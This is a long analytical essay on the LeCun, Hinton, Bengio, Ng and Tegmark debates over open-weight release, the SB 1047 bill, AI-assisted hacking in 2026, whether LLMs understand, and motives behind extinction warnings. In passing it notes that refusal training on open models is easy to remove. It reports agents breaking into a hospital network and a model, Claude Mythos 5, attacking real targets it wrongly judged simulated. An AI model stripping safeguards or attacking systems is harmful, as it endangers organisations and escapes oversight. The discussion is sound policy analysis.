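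LeCun's call combined the opinion that extinction is very unlikely with the opinion that powerful models should be released openly. Someone could hold the first opinion and still not want to give hackers a powerful model. Bengio challenged both opinions in the comments. According to VentureBeat's paraphrase of the thread, he said that nobody yet knew how to design safe and powerful AI systems, and he called for much more investment in safety and governance. He compared open release of powerful systems to freely handing out dangerous weapons.

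Jason Eisner, a professor at Johns Hopkins University and director of research at Microsoft Semantic Machines, supported the comparison. Bengio agreed and added that nobody could reduce the risks to zero, but that restricting access to powerful systems would limit the harm.

LeCun answered that researchers should work on designing safe systems instead of imagining catastrophes, and that plenty of money was already going into safety. He rejected the comparison with weapons because AI was meant to enhance human intelligence, not to cause harm.

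His answer about purpose missed Bengio's point, which was about what people could do with a model. Manufacturers make ammonium nitrate fertiliser for growing crops, but bombers have used it in explosives, so many governments control who can buy it. They have not banned it, because farmers need it. Fertiliser is a better comparison than a weapon for something with many good uses and a few terrible ones. The comparison supports some restriction but doesn't establish how much.

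LeCun's point about safety funding is also weaker for open models than for closed ones. Developers spend much of that money training models to refuse dangerous requests, but a user who has the weights can train the model further on examples of compliance until it stops refusing. The blog post *Public Weights?* (2023) described such safeguards as trivial to remove. Its author otherwise liked open models but saw no way to keep releasing them safely until the safeguards became harder to remove.

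The same problem affects LeCun's objective-driven AI. If a developer published the whole system, a user could delete the guardrails and keep the planner. His arguments for built-in guardrails and for open release are therefore compatible only if the guardrails are very hard to remove or the people who remove them can't do much damage.

### Hinton's post about nuclear weapons

The argument moved to X at the end of October 2023. LeCun asked whether Skynet, the computer system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, could have taken over if it had been open source. Hinton then wrote: "Let's open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer." He added that the good guys "will always have bigger ones than the bad guys", so everything should be OK. DailyAI's copy of the post is dated 31 October 2023, and Benzinga's *'Let's Open Source Nuclear Weapons Too'* gives the same wording.

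According to Benzinga, LeCun replied that AI "is designed to make humanity smarter, not wipe out entire cities" and that he failed to see the relevance of the nuclear weapons analogy. He had drawn the same contrast in an earlier post, which got about 1,300 likes, where he added that nuclear weapons destroy complexity and AI increases it. He had also agreed with a user who complained that the analogy would mislead policymakers into protecting technology companies from competition.

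Hinton aimed his second sentence at a claim LeCun did make, that if AI can help bad people, it can also help good people protect themselves. Hinton had doubted this for months. Engadget's *AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton isn't convinced good AI will triumph* (2023) reported that he expressed this doubt at a Toronto conference in June. He later called for a ban on open-source models. In *AI can’t be slowed down, Hinton says*, Balakrishnan and McIntyre quoted him comparing the open release of big models to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an electronics chain.

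In another reply, LeCun recalled asking Tegmark at the Munk Debate why he wasn't worried that some students in his nuclear physics class might be "baby Hitlers". Universities teach nuclear physics to thousands of people, and none of them has built a bomb at home.

That is a real difference between AI and nuclear weapons, but it does not favour LeCun as clearly as he thought. A physics student cannot make a bomb without enriched uranium or plutonium, and governments guard both. Running a downloaded model takes only computers, so for attacks carried out entirely on a computer, governments have no equivalent material to guard.

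### What the weapons comparison assumes

Open release resembles handing out weapons if three things are true:

- The model lets attackers do more than they could with a search engine or a model they could get elsewhere.
- Attackers gain more from it than defenders do.
- The developer cannot take it back after discovering that it is dangerous.

LeCun argued that the models of 2023 gave attackers little help. He granted that an LLM might save someone a little time finding instructions for a bioweapon, but asked whether that person would know how to do the hard laboratory work. He made a similar point about misinformation in a post of 30 July, quoting Arvind Narayanan's view that the hard part for bad actors is distributing it and persuading people, not producing it, and that AI had not made that part easier (LeCun, 2023).

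That November, another user asked whether an LLM had ever given anyone harmful help that was not already freely available on the web. LeCun called this close to the most important question about short-term risks and answered, "No clear evidence so far", according to the Hugging Face file.

This was a fair reading of the evidence at the time. But Bengio and Hinton objected to releasing powerful systems, and no one could infer from Llama 2's weakness that its successors would be safe to release. LeCun himself expected those successors to be powerful. The same month, he told the Paris Peace Forum that AI assistants would eventually become smarter than people and serve as common infrastructure.

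LeCun also thought that secrecy would not work for long. Researchers change jobs and ideas spread, so a closed laboratory would have to open up or fall behind. He pointed to capable open models from around the world and said China was not far behind, with or without open release. If he was right, one company's refusal to publish a model would only delay its misuse, though the delay could still be valuable if defenders used it to fix the weaknesses that the model could exploit.

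Whether attackers or defenders have the advantage depends on the kind of attack. LeCun said that AI was often the best countermeasure to disinformation and cyberattacks. His argument is strongest for software, where a company can find a flaw, fix it and update millions of computers within days. It is weaker for biology, because developing, testing and distributing a vaccine takes months even when rushed. Hinton used the example of nuclear weapons, against which defences are poor, and so assumed the balance that best supported his argument.

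The claim that release is permanent holds up best, and the leak of Meta's first Llama model had already demonstrated it. In the autumn of 2023, LeCun told the Senate's intelligence committee that this model had not been open source. The blog post *AI 30 Dalle 3 and GPT 3.5 Instruct Turbo* quotes him as saying that Meta had "kind of vetted the people who could download the model", who were researchers and academics. But someone had posted the weights on the forum 4chan that March, about a week after Meta announced the model, and the company could not recall the copies.

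LeCun generally answered fears about AI by saying that "we" build it and therefore control the risks. That is plausible while "we" means a few engineering teams, but after an open release it includes everyone with a copy of the model and enough computing power to run it.

### LeCun's case for open release

LeCun argued both that the dangers were small and that open release would make AI safer and protect democracy. He set out the safety argument in his written evidence to the Senate committee, *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (LeCun, 2023), noting that the internet and cloud computing run on open-source software such as Linux. If outside researchers can test an AI model, he argued, they can find its weaknesses and an open community can help repair them. He also thought open release would let the United States improve its models faster than its adversaries could make use of them. He conceded that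 not every model can or should be open.

Some of the best evidence for the first claim came from people worried about AI. In a post in the Hugging Face file, another user pointed out that Tegmark and other safety researchers were using open models such as Llama 2 to do excellent work on how LLMs function internally. LeCun replied that he did acknowledge risks and that open research was the best way to understand and reduce them. Researchers outside the big companies could hardly have done that work without access to the weights.

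The comparison with Linux is less convincing for repairs. A programmer can usually fix a flaw in Linux by rewriting the faulty lines, but nobody can do that with a model's billions of weights. The developer can train a better version of the model, but someone who wants to misuse it can keep the old one. An attacker gains nothing by keeping an old copy of Linux, because the flaws he wants to exploit are on other people's machines.

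Companies also publish less than the word "open" suggests. Siegel (2026), an advocate of openness, complained that the leading open models come with the code to run them but without the code and data that produced them. He called the result "magic numbers you can run but cannot explain". Outsiders can test such a model, but they have little chance of tracing bad behavior to its source. They also have no promise that the company will publish its next model.

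LeCun's political argument began with the prediction that people would soon get nearly all their information through AI assistants. If regulators made open release impossible, he told Tegmark on X, a few companies on the American West Coast and in China would control everyone's "entire digital diet". He wanted people to help train open models much as volunteers write Wikipedia, so that the models would reflect all cultures.

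LeCun still held this view in 2026, after leaving Meta. In a speech transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he told a United Nations audience that no AI system is unbiased and that people need a variety of assistants for the same reason they need a varied press. Most countries cannot build a leading model alone, so he proposed a shared one. Each country or institution would train it on its own cultural material and send the others the resulting numbers but not the material. Anyone could then adapt the finished model for a particular population. LeCun said he had failed to interest Meta's leaders in the idea and had since started it with colleagues as Project Tapestry.

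In the same speech he said people had greatly overstated the dangers of hacking and bioweapons. He compared limiting access to AI with limiting the printing press in the 15th century and called it "medieval obscurantism". In 2023 he had used an example from a later period, saying that communist Romania required a licence to own a typewriter.

Ng agreed that access to AI was good in itself. In *Keep open source free*, a letter in his newsletter, he acknowledged that people can use intelligence to do harm, but said humanity had become much better off as it became smarter. He was surprised at how much time he and others had to spend persuading governments not to outlaw open release.

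Unlike a printing press, which only spreads what people have written, an AI agent can also carry out tasks for its user. Free speech is a good reason to let people read about computer viruses, but it is a much weaker justification for giving them an agent that can hack into hospital computers.

The worry about concentrated power is harder to answer, and people who favoured restrictions shared it. *Public Weights?* says that leaving LLMs to a few highly regulated organisations would be a massive loss. One compromise is to publish every model except the most powerful, which would fit LeCun's concession to the Senate. But he said in his UN speech that people will use the best system available. If he is right, a weaker open model might do little to protect cultural diversity, and governments cannot avoid choosing between a wider spread of power and tighter control over dangerous abilities.

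On 29 October 2023, Tegmark asked LeCun for arguments about extinction risk, and LeCun replied by defending open research. According to LeCun, Tegmark again asked him why AI would not kill everyone and said that this question was separate from open source.

Tegmark was right to separate the benefits of open models from the risk of losing control. Open models might help researchers, protect minority languages and weaken monopolies, and a sufficiently capable system might still escape human control. But a closed laboratory could also lose control of its system, and secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to notice. Someone who fears such an accident therefore needs a further reason to oppose open release, such as the number of people who could repeat the mistake once a model is public.

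### The 2024 fight over SB 1047

The dispute became a practical one in February 2024, when the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill SB 1047. In its final form, it covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks, and be able to shut their models down.

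LeCun had already opposed this kind of rule. On 1 November 2023 he wrote that regulating products was fine but regulating research and development was not, particularly with arbitrary limits on computation. He cited an old export control on fast computers, whose limit the PlayStation 2 console exceeded when it came out in 2000. The $100 million threshold largely addressed that objection, because a model that became cheap to train would no longer be covered.

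In June 2024 Yann LeCun argued on X that if developers were liable for what other people did with their technology, they would stop releasing it openly. Andrew Ng made a similar argument in his newsletter against California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. He said safety depends on how people use a technology, and he compared the bill to holding the maker of an electric motor responsible when someone puts the motor in a bomb.

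In August, Hinton and Bengio joined Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig in signing a letter that supported the bill and called it the bare minimum for effective regulation. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned that the shutdown requirement would devastate open-source development. By then, however, legislators had limited that requirement to copies under the developer's control, so Meta would not have had to switch off models running on other people's computers.

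LeCun's worry about liability had more substance. A developer could still have been liable if someone cheaply retrained its published model and caused a catastrophe. Both sides based their arguments on the fact that a release cannot be reversed. Bengio and Hinton thought the liability was reasonable because the developer was the last party able to prevent the harm, while LeCun and Ng thought it was unreasonable because the developer could not supervise the people who had downloaded the model.

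The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He agreed with LeCun and Ng that regulators should consider where people use a system and for what. But he also objected that smaller models might be just as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered, which does not support leaving open models unregulated.

### Attacks with open models in 2026

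By late 2026 there was much better evidence about misuse. On 24 November the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber agency, said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Johnson (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that attackers were combining software designed to test an organisation's defences with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to models that companies run on their own computers.

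Johnson also quoted Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike, which was tracking dozens of groups that let AI agents make decisions for them. Loui said that even older open models, such as the Chinese-made DeepSeek, worked well for attackers and that their safeguards were easy to overcome. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in, without saying how. The agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

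This counts partly against LeCun's claim that open models give attackers little. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported the agency's view that none of the weaknesses were new and that the agents' tools gave attackers no new capability. The agency thought ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen, but that attackers could now work more quickly, cheaply and persistently.

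That change can matter a great deal even if no single attack is new. Suppose 100 groups each attack 10 organisations a month and succeed 5 per cent of the time:

100 × 10 × 0.05 = 50 break-ins

AI agents then let each group attack 100 organisations, while defenders use AI to halve the success rate:

100 × 100 × 0.025 = 250 break-ins

The defenders have improved, but the number of break-ins has still risen fivefold. To bring it back to 50, they would have to cut the attackers' success rate to 0.5 per cent.

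Evidence supports LeCun's belief that AI helps defenders. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quoted Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, as saying that AI was helping people find and fix flaws "faster than ever". Developers of the kernel of Linux, the open-source system LeCun had cited to the Senate, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month.

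But finding a flaw is only part of defence, and David Chismon, another NCSC official, thought attackers had the advantage for now. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reported Chismon's reasoning that an attacking agent gets an immediate signal of whether a break-in has worked and can try again if it has not. A defending agent has no such clear signal, and it works on systems that people are using. Its mistakes may cause the disruption it was supposed to prevent, so a human has to check what it does.

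The NCSC's mention of resellers shows that keeping weights secret does not prevent misuse either. But a company can cut off a stolen account once it finds it, which is impossible with a private copy of DeepSeek. The reported statement did not include how many attacks used open models and how many used stolen access, so it is unclear from the statement how much a ban on open release would have helped.

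These attacks caused outages and break-ins, which are far less serious than extinction. The misuse of open models that comes closest to the extinction argument is the one *Public Weights?* warns about, in which an LLM guides someone through creating a pandemic. Hacking is a poor comparison for that danger because an AI agent can carry out an entire hack on a computer, while a person making a virus still needs the laboratory skills that LeCun mentioned. If AI removed the need for those skills, defenders would have nothing like a software update to release the next day.

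## How close was AI to human-level ability?

LeCun defended open release partly because he thought LLMs could not do very much. He thought they were far from human-level AI, meaning AI that can do everything people can, and that making them larwould not get them there. If he was right, the warnings about extinction concerned machines that nobody yet knew how to build. Hinton challenged him about this on X in late November 2023.

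### The exchange of November 2023

Hinton had said of AI systems in Toronto that October, "My guess is that they will take over", according to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*. He also attacked Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University who had long argued that neural networks understand very little. Marcus transcribed the passage in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton’s weakest argument*. In it, Hinton said that LLMs do not stitch together text they have read, because they store weights and not text. He also said that when they make things up, they are doing what people do all the time.

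On 25 November Hinton asked LeCun whether he thought LLMs understood what they said. LeCun replied that current designs lacked what they would need to match a cat, "never mind human level". His own summary, preserved in the Hugging Face file, listed the missing parts as world models and the ability to plan and reason. Marcus thought LeCun was making an argument that Marcus himself had made for years, that LLMs approximate well but are unreliable because their understanding is superficial.

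That part of the exchange was polite, but Hinton also accused LeCun that month of giving great weight to his own opinion and ignoring people who disagreed. Marcus reported in *Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O* that many users attacked Hinton in return. Marcus agreed that LeCun was a poor listener but thought Hinton had only an intuition about understanding and no real argument.

Ng and Google DeepMind's Nando de Freitas also joined in. On understanding, Ng was closer to Hinton than to LeCun. He wrote in a newsletter letter, *Does AI Understand the World?*, that he and Hinton had agreed in a recorded conversation that LLMs understand the world. He also discussed philosopher John Searle's story of a man who translates Chinese by following a rulebook without knowing any Chinese. A common answer is that the man and the rulebook together understand Chinese, just as a brain can understand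 things that no single neuron does.

Meanwhile, Tegmark and LeCun were arguing about regulation. European Union negotiators were deciding whether the EU's planned AI Act should cover foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Germany, France and Italy wanted the companies to regulate themselves. Cédric O, a former French digital economy minister, had co-founded the AI company Mistral and was leading its lobbying. *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (Meyer, 2023) quoted Tegmark telling O that former officeholders should stay out of politics "related to their former portfolio". LeCun reposted O's answer and sided with him. The argument was mostly about motives, but the negotiators also had to decide whether to regulate LLMs for their existing abilities or for abilities they might develop.

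### Two tests of understanding

In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) described researchers as divided over whether LLMs understand language, and the situations language describes, "in any important sense". Hinton and LeCun meant different things by understanding.

Hinton argued that a program cannot become really good at predicting the next word unless it understands the text. To continue "17 × 24 =" correctly, for example, a program must either have memorised the answer or be able to multiply. It could memorise common multiplications, but there are too many to memorise them all.

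In *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding "glorified autocomplete"* (2023), the statistician Andrew Gelman objected mainly to Hinton's account of how people think. People often answer by quick association, much as a phone completes a sentence, but they can also stop and reason logically. A program could therefore get very good at association without learning to reason. Hinton's argument doesn't rule this out. Training rewards a correct prediction however the network arrived at it, so only unfamiliar problems can show whether it used association or reasoning.

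Marcus pointed out that LLMs do memorise. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, *The New York Times* listed a hundred cases in which ChatGPT had reproduced long stretches of its articles. ChatGPT had also falsely said that Marcus owned a pet chicken called Henrietta, and he thought people hardly ever invent things so completely. This evidence shows that LLMs sometimes reproduce stored text, but not that they do nothing else.

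LeCun judged a system's understanding by its ability to plan, and his test was whether it had a world model, the part of his objective-driven design that makes predictions. A cat deciding whether to jump onto a shelf has to make a prediction of this kind. Stuart Russell pointed out in Brodsky's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* that AI researchers had long used world models. A chess program has a perfect one, because the rules determine the position after every move. LeCun wanted a machine that could learn one for the physical world, where nobody can write down all the rules.

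Tegmark had presented related evidence in a paper with Wes Gurnee a few weeks before the exchange. They examined Llama 2, a model released by LeCun's employer, and found that they could estimate a place's latitude and longitude from the network's internal numbers as it processed the place's name. The network had learned something about geography as well as word order. Marcus disagreed strongly with the paper. Even if Tegmark was right, LeCun was asking for the ability to predict what will happen when somebody moves things, which requires more than a map of where they are.

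The disagreement was partly one of degree. When LeCun later debated Adam Brown of Google DeepMind, the moderator asked whether LLMs understand meaning. According to Thoughtful Technologist's *Do LLMs Understand?*, Brown answered "yes" and LeCun answered "sort of".

### LeCun's argument that the worry was premature

LeCun's case against discussing extinction had four steps:

1. LLMs cannot plan or model the physical world.
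2. Making them larger and training them on more text will not give them these abilities.
3. Nobody has a design for human-level AI.
4. Nobody can work out how to control a machine without knowing its design, so talk of extinction is premature.

He usually supported the claim about planning with everyday comparisons. In slides for a talk (LeCun, 2024), he noted that any 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours and any 10-year-old can learn to clear the dinner table in one go. His technical argument, in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), was that an intelligent machine solves a new problem by search, with one part proposing solutions and another checking them, while a plain LLM produces its answer one piece at a time and never compares it with alternatives.

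In a 2025 talk quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, Yann LeCun said that reaching human-level AI by enlarging LLMs was "just not going to happen". In November 2023, he had noted on X that a person would need 20,000 years to read an LLM's training text, and that LLMs had still not learned that if A is B, then B is A. In the best-known example, GPT-4 could usually name Tom Cruise's mother but often failed to name her son.

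His main argument about scaling compared text with eyesight. He estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data, roughly as much as an LLM gets from all its training text. If the child is awake for 11 hours a day, the rate is plausible for a pair of eyes:

4 years × 365 days × 11 hours × 3,600 seconds ≈ 58 million seconds

10¹⁴ bytes ÷ 58 million seconds ≈ 1.7 million bytes per second

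But the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn. One moment of vision looks almost the same as the next, so most of the child's data is repetitive. People born blind take in far less data and reason as well as anyone else. The comparison is better evidence that children learn efficiently than that text contains too little information.

In May 2024, Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where he had led research on controlling very capable AI, and wrote that people urgently needed to work out how to control systems much smarter than themselves. LeCun replied on X that people would first need the beginning of a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. That October, he said that human-level AI could easily take decades, according to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*.

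LeCun's remark about the cat does not fit well with his own proposal. He had sketched a design, objective-driven AI, and argued from it that future machines would be safe. If a sketch is enough to show that a machine will be controllable, it is also enough for others to look for ways control might fail.

### The replies about speed and preparation

Bengio and Hinton could argue for concern without showing that human-level AI was close. According to Digital Trends' *AI pioneer says fears of existential threat are overblown*, Bengio accepted in 2023 that current systems were nowhere near posing an existential risk, but said there was "too much uncertainty" about where AI would be in a few years. AI's abilities had already grown faster than he and Hinton had expected. In May 2023, Hinton wrote on X that he expected digital intelligence to overtake people in 5 to 20 years. He had little confidence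 in the estimate and thought the uncertainty was itself a reason to worry now.

How urgent the problem is also depends on how long a solution would take. Suppose human-level AI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 40 years, and researchers need 10 years to learn how to control it. The chance that it arrives before they are ready is:

start now: 10 ÷ 40 = 25 per cent

start in 10 years: 20 ÷ 40 = 50 per cent

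On these assumptions the average wait is 20 years, which fits LeCun's "decades", and delay still doubles the danger.

LeCun would reject the assumption that researchers can make progress before they know the design. His objection is reasonable for detailed engineering but much weaker for laws, outside audits and emergency plans, which depend little on how a machine works. It also fails if human-level AI turns out to be a more developed LLM, because researchers already had LLMs to study. His case for waiting therefore depended heavily on LLMs being a dead end, as he believed.

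### Understanding, timing and danger

The posts of November 2023 mixed three questions: whether LLMs understand anything, when human-level AI will arrive, and whether it would be dangerous. The participants' views show that answering one does not settle the others. Hinton thought that LLMs understand and that AI might take over. Ng agreed with him about understanding but thought the fear of a takeover was exaggerated. Marcus agreed with LeCun about understanding, but he called Tegmark the clear winner on regulation and said LeCun had no plausible argument about risk.

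Whether a lack of understanding makes a system safe depends on what "understanding" means. If it means conscious experience, or grasping meaning as a person does, lacking it has no direct bearing on danger. A chess program may have neither and can still beat every human player. *Against LLM Reductionism* similarly argues that labels such as "pattern matcher" and "look-up table" poorly describe what LLMs can do.

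If understanding means the ability to predict the results of one's actions, LeCun's inference is much better. A machine that cannot make such predictions will struggle to outwit people who can, so it is unlikely to take over. But it could still do harm by accident or in the hands of someone malicious. In a talk reported by Brown University (2026), LeCun presented world models as crucial to AI that can act safely. By that reasoning, a company that lets an LLM act without one is taking a risk. In 2026, for example, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real targets after wrongly concluding that they were simulated.

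The arrival date of human-level AI does not determine whether it will be safe, though an early date would leave less time to find out. In one of his most popular posts of late 2023, with about 6,300 likes, LeCun said there would be superhuman AI and that it would remain under human control. Evidence that LLMs cannot plan supports a later date, but his claim about control depends on the separate argument about objectives and guardrails.

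### How the predictions turned out

In 2023 LeCun forecast that developers would largely abandon LLMs within a few years. That November he wrote that making them larger was giving diminishing returns and that the next leap would come from a new architecture, perhaps his own. At the end of 2026 the leading companies still built their best systems around LLMs. LeCun had meanwhile moved his forecast to a later date. Founding Fuel's *Are LLMs Just Clever Parrots?* (2025) reported that he expected existing LLMs to be largely obsolete within five years.

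LeCun was more accurate about what LLMs lacked. In late 2023 he complained that they went straight from prompt to answer without reasoning. Developers later trained them to write out long chains of reasoning first, and rewarded them for correct answers to problems that software could check. Some systems also produce many attempts and use a second network to choose the best. LeCun told Manyika that these systems were no longer pure LLMs and that their method was a very primitive kind of search. He has a point that search was missing, but developers added it to LLMs instead of replacing them. This search also works through written text, whereas LeCun thinks a machine should search through abstract representations.

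The clearest evidence against his view that LLMs mostly retrieve what they have read comes from mathematics. In November 2026, the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster way to find the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a network, a problem that had been open for decades. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, as Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that month. The model may have combined known techniques, as mathematicians do, but it could not have retrieved the solution because nobody had found it before.

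Scores on tests of reasoning in unfamiliar situations rose even faster. ARC-AGI-3 puts the player in small game-like environments without explaining the rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1 per cent. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard version, and 100 per cent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that LLM-based systems cannot plan, at least for tasks on a screen.

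The results in software were more mixed. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, LeCun said that agents "cannot exist without predicting consequences of actions" and that LLMs could not make such predictions, according to Capacity's *Yann LeCun slams AGI hype, says human-level AI is years away* (2026). That summer, LLM agents carried out long series of steps to break into companies' computers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

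LeCun's best evidence still came from the physical world. In New Delhi he asked why systems that pass the bar exam and win mathematical Olympiads had not led to domestic robots, or to cars that learn to drive in 20 hours as teenagers do. He concluded that AI was "missing something big". Waymo's driverless taxis are not quite a counterexample, because, as LeCun noted in 2023 while praising their safety record, they had needed mapped streets, many kinds of sensor and a decade of data. AI that cannot clear a table is not human-level in every respect, but it may still be able to attack a hospital's computers, so the missing abilities are only partly reassuring about danger.

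Asked at the same summit whether superintelligence would arrive soon, LeCun replied "Possibly not in mine", apparently meaning his lifetime, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026). He was 65. In December 2023 he had been more specific, saying that "not any time soon" meant "clearly not in the next 5 years", or before December 2028. Hinton's May 2023 estimate of 5 to 20 years covers 2028 to 2043. Both men could therefore be right about the date, although LeCun thought it left time to wait and Hinton thought people should start preparing at once.

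## Accusations about motives

In late October 2023, the researchers also began to argue about each other's motives. LeCun and Ng said large companies were using the fear of extinction to get rid of competitors. Their critics pointed out that LeCun worked for a large company himself.

LeCun and Ng accused the companies of regulatory capture, which here means that established companies shape rules to keep competitors out. A rule can do this even if it is the same for everyone. Suppose every developer of LLMs needs a licence, and the tests, lawyers and paperwork cost $10 million a year. A company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of it on the licence. A start-up with revenue of $5 million would have to spend twice what it earns. Volunteers who give their model away would have no revenue to cover the cost.

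In June 2023, Fortune reported that OpenAI and Microsoft supported new agencies with the power to license the training of very large models. LeCun already thought the companies wanted to suppress open models and poorer start-ups.

### 29 to 31 October 2023

On 29 October, shortly before the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety, Tegmark told LeCun on X that he would love to hear "arguments rather than acronyms". According to DailyAI's copy of the post, he then thanked Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, for realising that the case for extinction risk "can't be refuted with snark and corporate lobbying alone". He credited that case to Alan Turing, Hinton, Bengio and Russell, and to Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

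Tegmark's list included three company heads, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. LeCun replied to him the same day that they were "the ones doing massive corporate lobbying" and were attempting regulatory capture. He said Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open research. He also said he had already made plenty of arguments, according to The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*.

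LeCun had accused the executives of serving their companies and the scientists of helping them. In the same post, he warned Tegmark that if "your fearmongering campaigns" succeeded, a few companies would control AI. Some press coverage omitted the distinction between the two groups. NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim* presented the warning to Tegmark as an attack on Hassabis and the other executives.

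Ng made a similar charge in an interview with *The Australian Financial Review*. He said some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction", and that lobbyists were using this fear as a weapon. Business Insider summarised him as saying that Big Tech was lying about some risks, but the sentences it quoted from him do not include the word "lying".

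Hinton replied on 31 October that Ng was calling the idea of extinction by AI "a big-tech conspiracy", and that his own departure from Google to speak freely was a "datapoint that does not fit". LeCun responded that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to protect their business by banning open research and open models, as Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) reported.

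LeCun also joked that day that at least one big technology company, meaning Meta, was publishing its models "and not lying about AI existential risk". He then wrote that lying was "a big word that I haven't used", which was hard to reconcile with the joke. In the posts quoted by VentureBeat, he said that some of the leaders were "genuinely worried" but were wrong and exaggerated the risk. He thought a superiority complex led them to believe that they, but not the public, could be trusted with AI. In another post, preserved in the Hugging Face file, he said he knew that Hassabis, at least, was sincere.

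Hassabis denied seeking regulatory capture. He told CNBC that he worried about immediate harms such as misinformation, about bad actors misusing AI, and about whether people could control future systems. He described misuse as a question of who gets access to the systems. Executives who sincerely feared misuse and executives who feared competition from open models would both want limits on those models, so it is hard to infer motives from the policies they support.

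### Sincerity, usefulness and truth

The posts mixed three charges against the people who warned about extinction:

- They do not believe their own warnings.
- They believe the warnings, but the warnings help large companies.
- The warnings are false.

Whether a claim about extinction risk is sincere, whether someone profits from it, and whether it is correct are separate questions. In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle described a similar case in parts of the American South, where Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers profited from the same bans by selling alcohol illegally. Neither the Baptists' sincerity nor the bootleggers' profit is evidence about how harmful alcohol is.

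LeCun made this kind of accusation in his reply to Hinton, casting Hinton and Bengio as the Baptists. Hinton's resignation does not rebut it, because a sincere scientist can help a lobbyist by accident. The resignation is better evidence against the charge of insincerity, but only in Hinton's case. Ng's quoted accusation was about companies, and Hinton had left one.

Hinton later gave a less dramatic account of his resignation. When Zhao (2025) asked what truth he had most wanted to tell when he left Google, he said he had left at 75 and had always planned to retire. He may well have timed his departure to speak freely, but he gave up less by leaving than a mid-career researcher would have. His warnings are still hard to explain as a service to Google, since he had no need to give them after retiring.

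There is also some evidence about the executives' motives. Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, before OpenAI existed and had products to promote, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By November 2023, when he had products to sell, he was saying that he did not think people would go extinct. One would expect the opposite if he had invented the fear to sell them, though a critic could say that he dropped it once it became inconvenient.

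Ng's phrase "large tech companies" was also too broad, since the heads of two of the richest companies in the industry did not promote fears of extinction. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told *WIRED* in June 2023 that he was not at all worried about human-level AI arriving soon. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called fears of an AI takeover closer to hysterical than valid.

The charge that the warnings helped large companies has better support, because OpenAI and Microsoft favoured licences for advanced AI models. But OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047, the California bill that LeCun and Ng thought would crush open models. A company that wanted any rule that would hurt open competitors should have supported it. OpenAI said it preferred federal rules, so it may have wanted a different law rather than none. The opposition to SB 1047 is evidence against a simple plot to get AI regulated, but companies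 may still have wanted rules they could shape.

Evidence about motives doesn't show whether AI could kill everyone. In one post, Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, called the belief in extinction risk a "quasi-religious ideology", which implies that the believers are sincere. She also said that Big Tech used it to promote its products and that it was "unmoored from scientific evidence". These claims are consistent with each other, but the last one needs evidence about AI, which a list of lobbying meetings cannot provide.

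### When a speaker's interest matters

A speaker's interest matters if it makes the warning equally likely whether or not the danger is real. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a danger is real. The head of a company would warn about it with probability 0.9 if it were real, and also with probability 0.9 if it were not. After the warning, the chance that the danger is real is:

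(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 10 per cent

If a speaker who profits from warning about extinction would give the same warning whether or not the danger was real, a listener learns nothing from it about the chance of extinction. The warning is no reason to lower that chance either, so it is a mistake to conclude that the danger is false because the speaker profits from it. The warning could lower the chance only if the speaker were more likely to give it when there was no danger.

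Now suppose a scientist would give the warning with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.2 if it were not:

(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 33 per cent

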